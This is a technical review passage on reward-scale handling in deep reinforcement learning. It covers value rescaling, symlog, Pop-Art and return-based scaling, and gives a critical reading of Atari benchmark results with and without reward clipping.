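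van Hasselt and colleagues see uses for such equations. People may prefer $1 now to $2 in a week, yet prefer $2 in 20 weeks to $1 in 19 weeks. No fixed discount factor produces this reversal. They prove that a suitable transformation of the reward, combined with ordinary discounting, reproduces the pattern when there is a single reward at the end. The match fails once rewards are frequent or depend on chance, much as the guarantee for value rescaling does. Such an equation can also serve as a substitute goal that is easier to learn than the real one, as discounting already does.

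### Two ways to remove the bias

The agent undervalues the gamble because it keeps only one number, the average of the compressed outcomes. Lindenberg and colleagues have the network learn the whole distribution of compressed outcomes instead. For the gamble, it would store 17.34 and 0, each with probability one half. To choose an action, the agent decompresses each outcome, getting 250 and 0, and then averages them to get 125. Lindenberg and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, these averages follow the ordinary uncompressed updates, so the optimal policy stays the same even when outcomes are random. They tested an agent based on this idea on 55 Atari games in which actions were sometimes repeated at random.

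van Seijen and colleagues found a repair that keeps a single average. They wanted agents to learn well with low discount factors, and used a logarithm for compression, which made the bias too large to ignore. Their algorithm does part of the averaging in ordinary points. It decompresses its current estimate, moves that a small fraction of the way towards the new target, and compresses the result. It then moves the stored value towards this compressed number.

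The same procedure works with h. Suppose the current estimate for the gamble is 125 points and the fraction is 0.1, the setting van Seijen and colleagues used on Atari. A win moves the intermediate target to 137.5 and a miss moves it to 112.5. Between these two numbers h is almost linear, so averaging after compression distorts the estimate only slightly. The estimate settles at about 122 points instead of 78, and the agent accepts the gamble. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that their logarithmic method reaches the true optimal values if the fraction shrinks to zero over time and the step sizes meet the usual conditions.

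A logarithm can't take negative numbers, so the agent splits each reward into a gain part and a loss part and learns a separate compressed value for each. It decompresses both and subtracts the loss value from the gain value before choosing an action. Another attempted fix, adding a constant to keep the logarithm's input positive, didn't give the even spacing between action values needed at low discount factors.

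### Do the estimates settle at all?

Whether learning converges to stable values is a separate question from whether those values are biased. The usual way to prove convergence is to show that the update is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two sets of estimates shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a fixed factor. Repeated updates then lead to the same values from every starting point.

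Pohlen and colleagues prove that T_h is a contraction, with or without chance, if

γ < 1 / (L_h × L_h⁻¹)

where L_h and L_h⁻¹ are the Lipschitz constants of h and its inverse. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For h the constant is ½ + ε, or 0.51, its slope at zero. For the inverse it is 1/ε, or 100, because one unit of output can stand for almost 100 points when values are very large. The discount factor must therefore be below 1/51, about 0.02. Their agent used 0.999.

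With a discount factor of 0.02, a reward two steps away would count for 0.04% of its value, so no agent could use it to plan a game. The guarantee doesn't cover the paper's own experiments. Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that their discount factor exceeds the limit, and they leave the question to later work. Assuming that values stay between −100 and 100 raises the limit only to about 0.12. A larger ε would also raise it, but to allow a discount factor of 0.999, ε would have to be about 500, and h would then be almost a straight line that enlarges values instead of compressing them.

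However, this condition is sufficient, not necessary. The deterministic proof above already gives convergence for every γ below 1. In games without negative rewards, a closer calculation gives it under chance too. If the next state is worth z points, a small error in the network's output for it reaches the current state multiplied by

γ × h′(r + γz) / h′(z)

where h′ is the slope of h. The slope falls as values rise, so this factor is largest when r is 0. Even then it is at most √γ, because the slope at γz is at most 1/√γ times the slope at z. With γ = 0.999 the factor is at most 0.9995, so errors always shrink. If the estimates start at zero or above, they converge, though under chance they converge to the biased values.

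Large losses make the general condition so strict. Suppose the next state is worth 10,000 points and the agent loses 9,990 points on the way there. With γ = 0.999, the current state is worth 0. If the network's output for the next state is too high by 1, the estimated value of that state is too high by about 67 points. Because h compresses values much less near zero, the current state's target is then too high by about 7.9. An error can thus grow in a single update, although it needn't keep growing afterwards.

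These results assume that the algorithm can store every value exactly. When a neural network learns about one state, it also changes its estimates for similar states. To keep learning stable at a discount factor of 0.999, Pohlen and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalises changes to the next state's estimate.

### R2D2, Agent57 and MuZero

*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) reports that value rescaling, which it calls target compression, had become the dominant way to learn from unclipped Atari rewards. Lindenberg and colleagues list R2D2, Agent57 and MuZero as DeepMind agents that used it successfully.

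R2D2 learns action values from the play of many parallel copies of the agent, using a network with a memory. It applies h to targets that span several steps. The algorithm adds up n discounted rewards in ordinary points, decompresses the network's estimate for the state n steps later, multiplies that by γⁿ, adds it to the sum and compresses the total:

y = h(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿh⁻¹(max q(sₙ, a)))

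*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) builds on R2D2 but uses two rewards, points from the game and a bonus that the agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. It trains a separate network for each. Both networks use compressed targets with Retrace, a method that also looks several steps ahead but corrects for the stored play having come from an older version of the policy. The discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999, even further above the limit of 0.02.

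To choose an action, Agent57 has to combine the two values. The exact way would be to decompress both, add them with a weight β on the bonus, and compress the sum. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared this with adding the compressed values directly, using the same weight. They found little difference in performance and chose the direct sum.

Adding the values before compressing them can nevertheless lead to a different choice than adding them afterward. Suppose β is 1, one action is worth 1,000 game points and no bonus, and another is worth 900 points and a bonus of 20. The first has the higher total, 1,000 to 920. If the values are compressed separately, the first action is worth 40.6 and the second 38.0 + 3.8 = 41.8, so the agent takes the second. Separate compression gives a small bonus more weight relative to a large score. This hardly matters when β is close to zero, as it is for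 the policies meant to score points rather than explore.

MuZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, compresses values with h and represents them as categories. Its network outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of compressed values instead of a single number. If the categories are whole numbers, a compressed target of 10.05 becomes a probability of 95% on 10 and 5% on 11, and the average weighted by these probabilities is 10.05.

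Predicting categories doesn't remove the bias by itself. A network trained on the gamble would divide its probability between 0 and values around 17.34. If the agent averages these and then decompresses the result, it again values the gamble at 78 points. To remove the bias, it would have to decompress each category before averaging, as in the method of Lindenberg and colleagues.

### DreamerV3's symlog

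DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, compresses with a logarithm. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, give the function, called symlog, and its inverse, symexp:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

symexp(x) = sign(x)(exp(|x|) − 1)

Like h, symlog is zero at zero and treats gains and losses symmetrically, but it compresses large values much more. It turns 100 into 4.6, 10,000 into 9.2 and 1,000,000 into 13.8, while h turns 1,000,000 into 10,999. Symlog has no term like εz, so its curve keeps flattening, and a small error in a large output can mean an enormous error in points. Dann and Thangarajah note that the inverse of a logarithmic function therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and the contraction guarantee disappears altogether.

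Symlog also produces a larger bias than h when outcomes are random. An even chance of 250 points or nothing has a true average of 125 points. Its average symlog is 2.76, which decompresses to about 15 points, while the same calculation with h gives 78.

How much this affects behaviour depends on how the agent uses the value. Sullivan and colleagues added symlog to PPO, an algorithm that learns a policy directly and uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the return the agent can expect from each state. The critic learns to predict compressed returns, which the algorithm converts back into points before using them. They also tried a critic with 255 categories between −20 and 20 on the symlog scale, covering returns of up to about 485 million points in either direction.

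PPO raises the probability of actions that bring more than the critic predicted, and it measures the difference in ordinary points. The gamble averages 125 points, so if its result comes immediately, the agent can learn to prefer it to the sure 100 however badly the critic estimates the starting state. The bias matters when the result comes later and PPO relies on the critic's estimate of a state in which the gamble is still undecided. The critic estimates that state at about 15 points, so the agent may avoid it.

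## Pop-Art: normalising the learning targets instead of the reward

Value rescaling compresses values with a curve, which biases an agent's choices when outcomes depend on chance. Pop-Art avoids this bias by rescaling linearly. It subtracts one number from every learning target and divides the result by another. It estimates both numbers during training, so nobody has to know a game's scoring scale in advance. Van Hasselt and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* to replace reward clipping in DQN. The name is short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

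### Tracking the mean and spread

The algorithm keeps a running mean μ of the learning targets and a running spread σ, their standard deviation. Each new target y changes both:

μₜ = (1 − β)μₜ₋₁ + βyₜ

νₜ = (1 − β)νₜ₋₁ + βyₜ²

σₜ² = νₜ − μₜ²

Here ν is a running mean of the squared targets, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast old targets lose influence. On Atari, van Hasselt and colleagues set β to 0.0001, so a target loses half its influence after about 6,900 more targets. Older targets have to count for less because targets grow as the agent improves and earns higher returns.

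The network learns the normalised target, (y − μ)/σ. Its output n is therefore a normalised value too, and the algorithm converts it back into points with

v = σn + μ

In the earlier Ms. Pac-Man example, a 1,600-point ghost gave a target of 1,897 for a move that the network valued at 400. If the mean is 500 and the spread is 400, the normalised target is 3.49 and the normalised estimate is −0.25, so the error is 3.74 instead of 1,497. The ghost still counts for its full 1,600 points, because the algorithm converts the next state's value into points before it adds the reward.

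### Keeping the old values in place

Normalising alone creates a new problem because the network's value estimates, in points, depend on μ and σ. Whenever these change, the estimates change for every state in the game, including those that were already accurate.

Suppose the spread is 10, the mean is 50 and the network outputs 3 for some state. The state's value is 10 × 3 + 50 = 80 points. The agent then discovers a richer part of the game, which raises the spread to 20 and the mean to 100. If the network still outputs 3, the value becomes 20 × 3 + 100 = 160 points, although the agent has learned nothing new about that state.

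Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same moment. That layer computes n = w·x + b, where x stands for the outputs of the layer below, w for the weights and b for a constant. When the statistics change from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, the algorithm sets

w′ = (σ/σ′)w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

In the example, the weights halve and b becomes b/2 − 2.5. The output of 3 becomes 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, and the value is 20 × (−1) + 100 = 80 points, as before. The value stays the same for every state, because substituting w′ and b′ into σ′(w′·x + b′) + μ′ gives σ(w·x + b) + μ.

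The last layer therefore changes twice for each target. The algorithm first updates the statistics and corrects the last layer so that the unnormalised predictions stay the same. It then takes an ordinary learning step towards the normalised target.

### How large a normalised target can get

This order matters most when a target arrives that is far larger than any before it. Because the statistics change first, the new target raises the spread by which the algorithm is about to divide it. van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a normalised target always lies between

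−√((1 − β)/β) and +√((1 − β)/β)

whatever the targets are. With β at 0.0001, the limits are just inside −100 and 100.

The proof is short. Let D be the distance from the old mean to the new target. The mean moves by βD, which leaves the target (1 − β)D away from it. The formulas above also give

σₜ² = (1 − β)σₜ₋₁² + β(1 − β)D²

so the new spread is at least √(β(1 − β)) times the size of D. Dividing the remaining distance by this smallest possible spread gives the limit. For example, if the mean is 0, the spread is 1 and a target of 1,000,000 arrives, the spread jumps to about 10,000 and the normalised target is about 100.

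A larger β tightens the limits on the normalised targets. With β at 0.5, they stay between −1 and 1, but the statistics then follow the latest few targets so closely that the normalised targets lose much of their spread. The paper's appendix describes an extra setting that shrinks the targets without this side effect, and a version that normalises by percentiles instead. Van Hasselt and colleagues leave open whether the mean and standard deviation are always the best choice.

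The spread also needs a lower limit. Before an agent has earned any points, its targets may all be nearly equal, and dividing by a spread close to zero would turn tiny differences into large ones.

### Why large targets affect the lower layers most

Large errors cause large updates throughout the network, but the effect is strongest in the layers below the last one. The error reaches those layers through the last layer's weights, so their updates are proportional to the error multiplied by those weights. If a game's targets double, the errors double, and the last layer's weights also have to double to produce values of the right size. The updates to the lower layers therefore become four times as large.

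If one game's targets are 1,000 times as large as another's, its updates to the last layer are 1,000 times as large, and its updates to the lower layers are a million times as large. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that larger updates are appropriate in the last layer because it has to produce larger numbers. The lower layers only represent what is on the screen, so there is no good reason for their updates to depend on how a game counts points.

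This suggests another algorithm that leaves the targets in points and divides every update to the lower layers by σ². Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to Pop-Art under plain gradient descent. If both algorithms start from the same network and use the same sequence of means and spreads, their lower layers stay identical and they give the same values for every input.

The equivalence also shows how Pop-Art differs from RMSProp and Adam, a similar optimiser. Both optimisers even out the size of the updates in every layer, including the last, where the updates should grow with the targets. Pop-Art can be combined with either, and van Hasselt and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

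### A test with rare, huge targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested Pop-Art outside games, by training a small network to read a binary number and output its value. The network had three hidden layers of ten units each. Nearly all the numbers were random integers from 0 to 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535, which in binary is sixteen ones. The researchers measured the network's error on each example before training on it, in 50 runs of 5,000 examples each.

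"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" compares plain gradient descent, normalisation without the last-layer correction (called Art), and full Pop-Art. To make the comparison fair, it uses the best settings for each method from a grid search between 0.00001 and 1.

| Method | Best step size | Best β | Error between the huge targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.0003 | none | Hardly falls |
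| Art | 0.003 | 0.0001 | Falls faster, but is high after each huge target |
| Pop-Art | 0.003 | 0.3 | Lowest overall |

Plain gradient descent needed a small step size to stay stable on the huge targets, and with small steps it learned little from the ordinary ones. Art could use steps ten times as large. But each huge target changed Art's statistics, which changed its outputs for all the small numbers, so it had to keep β very low. Pop-Art corrects its outputs for these changes, so it could use a β about 3,000 times as high. At that setting, no normalised target can exceed about 1.5, compared with 100 for Art.

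The result shows that both halves of the algorithm matter, at least on a task designed around rare outliers. The researchers also tried RMSProp, which did about as well as plain gradient descent.

### Gradient sizes on 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues used Double DQN for Atari, a variant of DQN that corrects the original's tendency to overestimate action values. They trained one version with the usual clipping of rewards and errors, one without clipping, and one with Pop-Art instead. For each game they recorded the median size of the gradient, which determines how far one update moves the network's weights.

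| Version | Range covering 95% of the games' median gradient sizes |
|---|---|
| No clipping | More than six orders of magnitude |
| Clipping | Almost four orders of magnitude |
| Pop-Art, no clipping | Less than two orders of magnitude (about 1 to 20) |

Clipping still leaves returns that vary widely between games because it limits the size of each reward but not how often rewards come. A game that gives a reward every few steps produces much larger returns than one that gives a reward once a minute. Pop-Art normalises the learning targets, which reflect both the size and the frequency of rewards.

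A narrow range makes it easier to find one step size that works for every game, but it doesn't guarantee better play. Overall, the Pop-Art agent scored slightly better than the agent trained on clipped rewards, with large gains in some games and large losses in others.

Reviewers for the 2016 NIPS conference said the paper by van Hasselt and colleagues lacked several comparisons. One wanted Pop-Art combined with clipping, to learn whether the two serve different purposes. Another asked for a baseline that knew the true scale of each game from the start. A third pointed out that optimisers with adaptive step sizes, such as Adam, might already solve the problem. Later experiments addressed the first and third points.

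### In a single game, the goal stays the same

One reviewer also worried that a badly chosen normalisation might distort the reward, as clipping does. In principle, Pop-Art can't do this within a single game, because it adds up rewards in points and normalises only the resulting target. All actions share the same μ and σ, so the action with the highest normalised output also has the highest value in points.

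This also holds when rewards are random, because averaging and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then averaging. In the earlier example, the agent chose between a sure 100 points and an even chance of 250 points or nothing, and value rescaling led it to take the sure 100. With a mean of 100 and a spread of 50, the gamble's outcomes become 3 and −2. Their average is 0.5, which converts back to the correct 125 points. The sure 100 becomes 0, so the agent chooses the gamble.

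Subtracting the mean is harmless too, although an earlier section showed that subtracting a constant from every reward can make an agent end a game early. Pop-Art subtracts μ once from each target and adds it back before using the value again, so the subtraction gives the agent no incentive to shorten the game.

As with any division by a constant, a game's small rewards may still become too small for the network to learn from. Pop-Art later failed for much the same reason on Ponglantis, a game that researchers built to mix small rewards with very large ones.

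### With many games, the spread sets each game's weight

DQN trains a separate network for each game. When a single network has to play many games, dividing each game's targets by their spread affects both the size of the network's steps and how much each game influences what it learns.

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), Hessel, Soyer and colleagues combined Pop-Art with IMPALA, a DeepMind agent in which many copies play at once and send their experience to one learner. Like PPO, IMPALA has a policy and a critic. The researchers gave the critic a separate output for each game, with its own mean and spread. All games shared one policy, which received no label identifying the game. The critic is needed only during training, so the finished agent has to recognise the game from the screen.

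The policy learns from the difference between the return G and the critic's estimate v. For game i, this difference becomes

(G − μᵢ)/σᵢ − nᵢ = (G − vᵢ)/σᵢ

which is the ordinary difference in points, divided by that game's spread. The shared policy is thus trained to raise a weighted sum of the scores, in which a point in game i has a weight of 1/σᵢ.

Suppose a change to the network would gain 100 points in a game with a spread of 1,000 and lose 1 point in a game with a spread of 1. The change is worth 99 points in raw score, but after normalisation it is worth 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so training discourages it. In practice the games share a network of limited capacity, so the weight given to each game affects which ones the agent learns well. A large enough network might avoid this trade-off by playing every game as well as possible.

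In *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets*, their summary of the work for DeepMind's website, van Hasselt and Hessel (2018) say that the agent was meant to treat the games as equally valuable for learning, whatever their reward scales. This is a sensible choice but not the only one, since there is no natural way to convert points in Pong into points in Ms. Pac-Man. The weights also depend on how well the agent is playing, because each point in a game counts for less as the spread of the agent's own returns in that game grows. In the runs of Hessel and colleagues without clipping, the running mean rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling. In Crazy Climber and Q*bert, the statistics changed by several orders of magnitude during training.

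### One agent for 57 games

Hessel and colleagues trained agents on all 57 games at once, with and without clipped rewards. Each agent trained on about 11.4 billion frames, the same total as 57 separate DQN agents trained on 200 million frames each. The table gives the median human-normalised score, where random play is 0% and a reference human is 100%. Random starts slightly vary the opening of each game, while human starts begin from positions reached in human play.

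| Agent | Training reward | Random starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | Clipped | 59.7% | 28.5% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | Clipped | 110.7% | 101.5% |
| IMPALA | Unclipped | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | Unclipped | 107.0% | 93.7% |

Without clipping or Pop-Art, IMPALA learned nothing on at least half of the games. Pop-Art raised its median from 0.3% to 107.0%. (The paper's text gives 101% for the second number, but the results table has 107.0%.)

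Pop-Art also nearly doubled the median when rewards were already clipped. This answers the reviewer's question about combining the two, at least for an agent that learns many games together. Clipping makes individual rewards similar in size, but games with frequent rewards still dominate the training of a shared network, and Pop-Art corrects for that. With Pop-Art, removing the clipping didn't raise the median.

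Hessel and colleagues checked whether the extra critic outputs explained the gain. They trained another IMPALA agent with a separate output for each game but no normalisation. It did slightly worse than the original, so the improvement came from the normalisation.

"Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt" describes both Pop-Art agents as the first single agents to surpass median human performance on the full set of games. However, the unclipped agent's median score from human starts was below 100%. A median above 100% means only that the agent beat the reference human in at least half of the games.

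Pop-Art also helped outside Atari. On 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments, it raised the average score from 60.6% to 73.5%, with each task's score capped at 100%. The researchers had squashed the rewards these agents learned from, so this result is about balancing tasks and doesn't show that Pop-Art can handle raw scores there.

This version of Pop-Art reverses the order of the steps, updating the network before the statistics, so the limit on normalised targets no longer protects the network from a sudden large target. Hessel and colleagues note that the original order would rescale updates sooner, but they didn't need it. Their agent also capped the size of its gradients.

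### Return-based scaling

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, proposed a simpler method. It leaves the targets and the network's outputs in points and divides only the error, by a number σ that they compute as

σ² = Var(r) + Var(γ) × E(G²)

Var(r) is the variance of the rewards, and E(G²) is the average squared return. The discount factor γ varies because it drops to zero on the last step of a game, when no rewards follow. If a game lasts T steps and γ is otherwise close to 1, its variance is about 1/T.

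For example, suppose a game lasts 1,000 steps, its rewards have a variance of 4 and its average squared return is 10,000. Then σ² is about 4 + 10 = 14, and the algorithm divides errors by about 3.7. The formula estimates how large errors typically are early in training. Pop-Art uses the spread of the returns, which can predict this poorly, because returns may range widely over a game but change so gradually from one step to the next that the errors are small.

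The method has no settings to tune and doesn't have to rewrite the last layer. It averages over all the experience the agent has had, whereas Pop-Art gives more weight to recent targets.

Schaul and colleagues tested it on 57 Atari games with an agent based on R2D2, using a billion frames and one run per game. In an agent with a single value output, scaling made no meaningful difference. They attribute this mainly to the agent's optimiser, Adam, which already kept updates similar in size across games with very different errors. When they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, the agent did about as well as random play at every learning rate they tried.

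This supports the reviewer's suggestion that an adaptive optimiser might be enough, at least for an agent that learns one game and predicts one value. Among the single-output agents, reward clipping gave the highest average score, ahead of Pop-Art and both kinds of scaling.

As in the multi-game experiment, normalisation was most useful when one network had to learn several goals. Here the network learned ten values at once, one for each combination of five discount factors with clipped or unclipped rewards, and the agent chose which value to follow according to the full game score. Without scaling, this agent did about as well as one with a single value, while return-based scaling improved it greatly. Pop-Art also helped, but the median score was far lower than with return-based scaling.

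Schaul and colleagues didn't tune Pop-Art's settings, which weakens their comparison with it. They set β to 0.001 and kept the spread between 0.001 and 1,000. This may have mattered in Asterix, where the six-digit score counter resets at a million, so the agent appears to lose 1,000,000 points in one step. Pop-Art's performance collapsed repeatedly in this game, while return-based scaling stayed stable. Schaul and colleagues attribute the collapses to Pop-Art's quickly changing statistics, but the cap on the spread also disabled the method's protection against outliers. With β at 0.001, no normalised target should be larger than about 32, but a loss of a million divided by the maximum spread of 1,000 gives about −1,000.

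Another of their experiments shows why subtracting the mean can help. In Skiing, the agent receives a large negative reward at every step, so all values are far below zero, while a new network's estimates start near zero. The agent needed up to 500 million frames just to get the average value right. Starting the network at the average return removed this delay, and the agent passed the human score after two billion frames. Pop-Art's running mean makes a similar correction automatically.

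### Catch at three reward scales

If Pop-Art fully removed the effect of reward scale, an agent would learn a game equally well whether a success was worth a thousandth of a point or a thousand points. Luo (2026) tested this in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* on Catch, a small game where the player catches a falling ball with a paddle. The agent used A2C, another algorithm with a policy and a critic. Luo multiplied all rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and ran each version 12 times. A score of 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play.

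| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

When the rewards were large, the agent failed completely without Pop-Art and played almost perfectly with it. Pop-Art made no difference when the rewards were tiny, and it slightly reduced performance at the normal scale. Disco103, a learning rule that other researchers had found by automated search, scored 0.83 at the smallest scale, so the game can be learned with tiny rewards.

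Luo doesn't identify the cause of the failure. It may be the small bonus A2C gives the agent for varying its actions, which doesn't shrink when the rewards do. If this agent normalised only the critic's targets, its policy would still have learned from rewards of about 0.001, and the bonus could have outweighed them. A lower limit on the spread could also have caused the failure if it was set too high for such small targets. The version by Hessel and colleagues also divides the policy's learning signal by the spread, which would avoid the problem with the bonus.

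## Benchmark experiments: agents trained with and without clipping

Clipping could lower agents' game scores by making them pursue the wrong goal. Researchers have tested this by training agents with and without clipping on Atari games, usually the same set of 57. On average, agents trained on clipped rewards have scored about as well as agents trained on full rewards, and sometimes better, but the results differ widely from game to game. Most of the experiments also changed other parts of the agent, so it is hard to tell how much the reward contributed to any difference in scores.

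### Double DQN with and without Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Double DQN trained on clipped rewards with Double DQN trained on unclipped rewards using Pop-Art. They expected that removing clipping alone would hurt performance, because no single step size would suit every game, and that Pop-Art would recover much of the loss. They trained each agent on 200 million frames, then averaged the score of the best agent for each game over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. They published gradient sizes but no scores for the agent with neither clipping nor Pop-Art, so the evidence for their first prediction is indirect.

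The Pop-Art agent scored at least as high as the clipped agent in 32 of the 57 games. The table shows the four largest gains and four largest losses. The last column gives the change in human-normalised score, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped rewards | Full rewards with Pop-Art | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 | +1,920 |
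| Atlantis | 12,850 | 29,028 | 106,056 | 340,076 | +1,447 |
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 5,393 | 9,012 | +696 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 | +440 |
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −16.4 | −5.5 | −11.5 | −273 |
| James Bond | 29 | 303 | 1,358 | 508 | −311 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 | −621 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 | −17,977 |

Van Hasselt and colleagues report a median change of +0.4% and a mean change of +34%, and conclude that Pop-Art can replace clipping without lowering overall performance. The median comes from Pitfall!, where the clipped agent scored −29.9 and the Pop-Art agent −2.6. The human scored 6,464, so neither agent had learned to play. The 32 games where Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping include a tie in Montezuma's Revenge, where both agents scored zero. Without the tie, there were 31 gains and 25 losses. A fair coin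 tossed 56 times would land heads 31 or more times in about a quarter of trials.

The mean depends almost entirely on Video Pinball. The human beat random play there by only 1,411 points, so a loss of about 254,000 points becomes a drop of almost 18,000 percentage points. With the formula and scores in the paper's appendix, the mean change over all the games is about −260%, rather than the published +34%. Dividing the Video Pinball loss by the human's whole score of 17,668, instead of by 1,411, gives almost exactly the published figure, so a slip in this one game may explain the discrepancy. Without Video Pinball, the mean is about +60%, so the mean over all the games is a poor summary of the other 56.

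### What else differed between the two agents

The Pop-Art agent learned without reward clipping or error clipping, so either change could have affected its scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues also roughly tuned its step size, but took the clipped agent's scores from a 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues. They trained their own clipped agent too, but used it to measure gradients. Evaluating the best agent for each game tends to favour a method whose results fluctuate, because it can pick out a lucky high result. The table gives only one score per agent and game, and does not show how much repeating the training would change it.

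Some of the losses are clearly failures to learn. In three games, the Pop-Art agent scored less than random play:

| Game | Random play | Clipped rewards | Full rewards with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Wizard of Wor | 564 | 7,492 | 483 |
| Chopper Command | 811 | 5,809 | 775 |

An agent that had learned to pursue the full score with any success would have beaten random play. These results show that full rewards with Pop-Art were hard to learn from in these games, but not that the clipped reward was a better goal.

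### Games in which clipping changes nothing

Some games can serve as controls because all their rewards are −1, 0 or +1. In Pong and Surround, each point won or lost changes the score by one, as does each goal in Ice Hockey. In Freeway, the player earns one point for each safe road crossing. Clipping does not change these rewards, so the agents trained with and without it had the same goal, and any difference in their scores must come from something else.

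| Game | Clipped rewards | Full rewards with Pop-Art | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.6 | −1 |
| Freeway | 33.3 | 33.4 | 0 |
| Surround | −2.9 | −2.5 | +2 |
| Ice Hockey | −2.7 | −4.1 | −12 |
| Tennis | −22.8 | 12.1 | +225 |

Scores in the first four games barely changed, but Pong is weak evidence because both agents scored close to the maximum of 21.

Results in Tennis changed a great deal, but the game is a control only if each point counts as one there too. In the two-player version, a player gets +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, and nothing extra for winning a game, according to the Farama Foundation's Atari documentation. For the single-player version, which these agents played, the foundation says only that scoring follows the sport and that a match lasts one set. Published scores fit the two-player rule. A player who wins a set 6–0 without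 losing a point wins 24 points, and HyperAI's leaderboard *atari games on atari 2600 tennis* includes an agent with a score of exactly 24.

If that is the rule, a changed goal can't explain the jump from −22.8 to 12.1, because the clipped agent did badly by its own training reward. The Farama Foundation explains that no point begins until the player serves. An agent that never serves therefore scores 0, while the clipped agent scored −22.8, hardly better than random play at −23.8.

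Other results for Tennis vary just as widely. HyperAI lists two scores for DQN, −2.5 and 12.2, from different papers. DQN learns from clipped rewards, yet its higher score almost equals the Pop-Art agent's 12.1. R2D2, which learns from unclipped rewards, scored −0.1.

Only ten of the 57 games changed by more than Tennis did. In the other 46, a difference in training could in principle explain the whole change, even if the reward had no effect. The other four controls hardly changed, so Tennis may be unusually erratic, and real effects in those 46 games remain possible. But a change of 50 or 100 percentage points in a single game isn't good evidence that clipping altered what the agent pursued.

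### An actor-critic agent with eight runs per game

Hessel and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in their 2019 study of inductive biases, the assumptions that designers build into an agent. They trained A2C agents on each of the 57 games with clipped rewards, full rewards normalised by Pop-Art, or full rewards without normalisation, and kept the rest of the agent's design the same. They trained each version eight times per game from different random starting points, averaged the scores, and took the median human-normalised score across games.

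The agent with full rewards and no normalisation did very poorly. Adding Pop-Art improved its results greatly, even though its optimiser, RMSProp, and a cap on the size of its gradients should already have given it some protection against large rewards. Clipping still kept "a significant edge" over Pop-Art. It was the only built-in assumption in the study that still clearly outperformed its more general replacement.

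However, Pop-Art scored much higher than clipping in several games. In Centipede, for example, the clipped agent got stuck with a poor policy. Centipede also showed one of the largest gains with Double DQN, so two different learning algorithms have done much better there without clipping. This makes it a more convincing case than a game with a large gain in only one experiment.

This comparison has weaknesses too. Hessel and colleagues show the overall result as learning curves and don't say how large clipping's lead is. They chose the learning rate using an early version of the agent without any of the adaptive components. If that version clipped its rewards, the learning rate may have suited clipping better than Pop-Art.

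The agents also learned discount factors during training, adjusting them to increase the undiscounted return. With Pop-Art, the time horizon, 1/(1 − γ), rose to almost 1,000 steps in games such as Robotank but fell in Surround and Double Dunk. The clipped agent may have settled on different horizons, in which case the two agents differed in how far ahead they planned as well as in how they valued each reward.

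Hessel and colleagues then tested an agent with all the usual Atari assumptions, including clipping, against the fully adaptive agent on 28 simulated control tasks. The adaptive agent did much better. But rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping to the range from −1 to 1 leaves them unchanged. The result supports the adaptive agent as a whole, but it isn't evidence either way on whether clipping gives agents the wrong goal.

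Likewise, in the previous section's experiments, neither Schaul and colleagues' single-value agents nor the multi-game Pop-Art agent scored higher overall without clipping.

### Value rescaling in Ape-X DQfD

Pohlen and colleagues introduced value rescaling as part of an agent called Ape-X DQfD, which learns from unclipped rewards, using the experience of 128 parallel copies of the agent and recordings of an expert human player. On the 42 games for which they had recordings, they compared it with earlier agents, including Ape-X DQN, which also runs many copies but learns from clipped rewards and without recordings.

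| Agent | Games at or above the average human | Median human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Ape-X DQN | 31 of 42 | 421% |
| Ape-X DQfD | 39 of 42 | 339% |
| Ape-X DQfD with a larger network | 40 of 42 | 702% |

With the standard network, Ape-X DQfD reached human level in more games but had a lower median score. Pohlen and colleagues describe this as trading higher peak scores in some games for good policies in more games. The larger network improved both the median score and the number of games at human level.

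The reward is only one of many possible causes. Ape-X DQfD also had the human recordings and used a discount factor of 0.999 instead of the usual 0.99. Its episodes continued after the agent lost a life. Most Atari agents treat a lost life as the end of the episode, which makes them more cautious. However, Ape-X DQN had 360 parallel copies to learn from.

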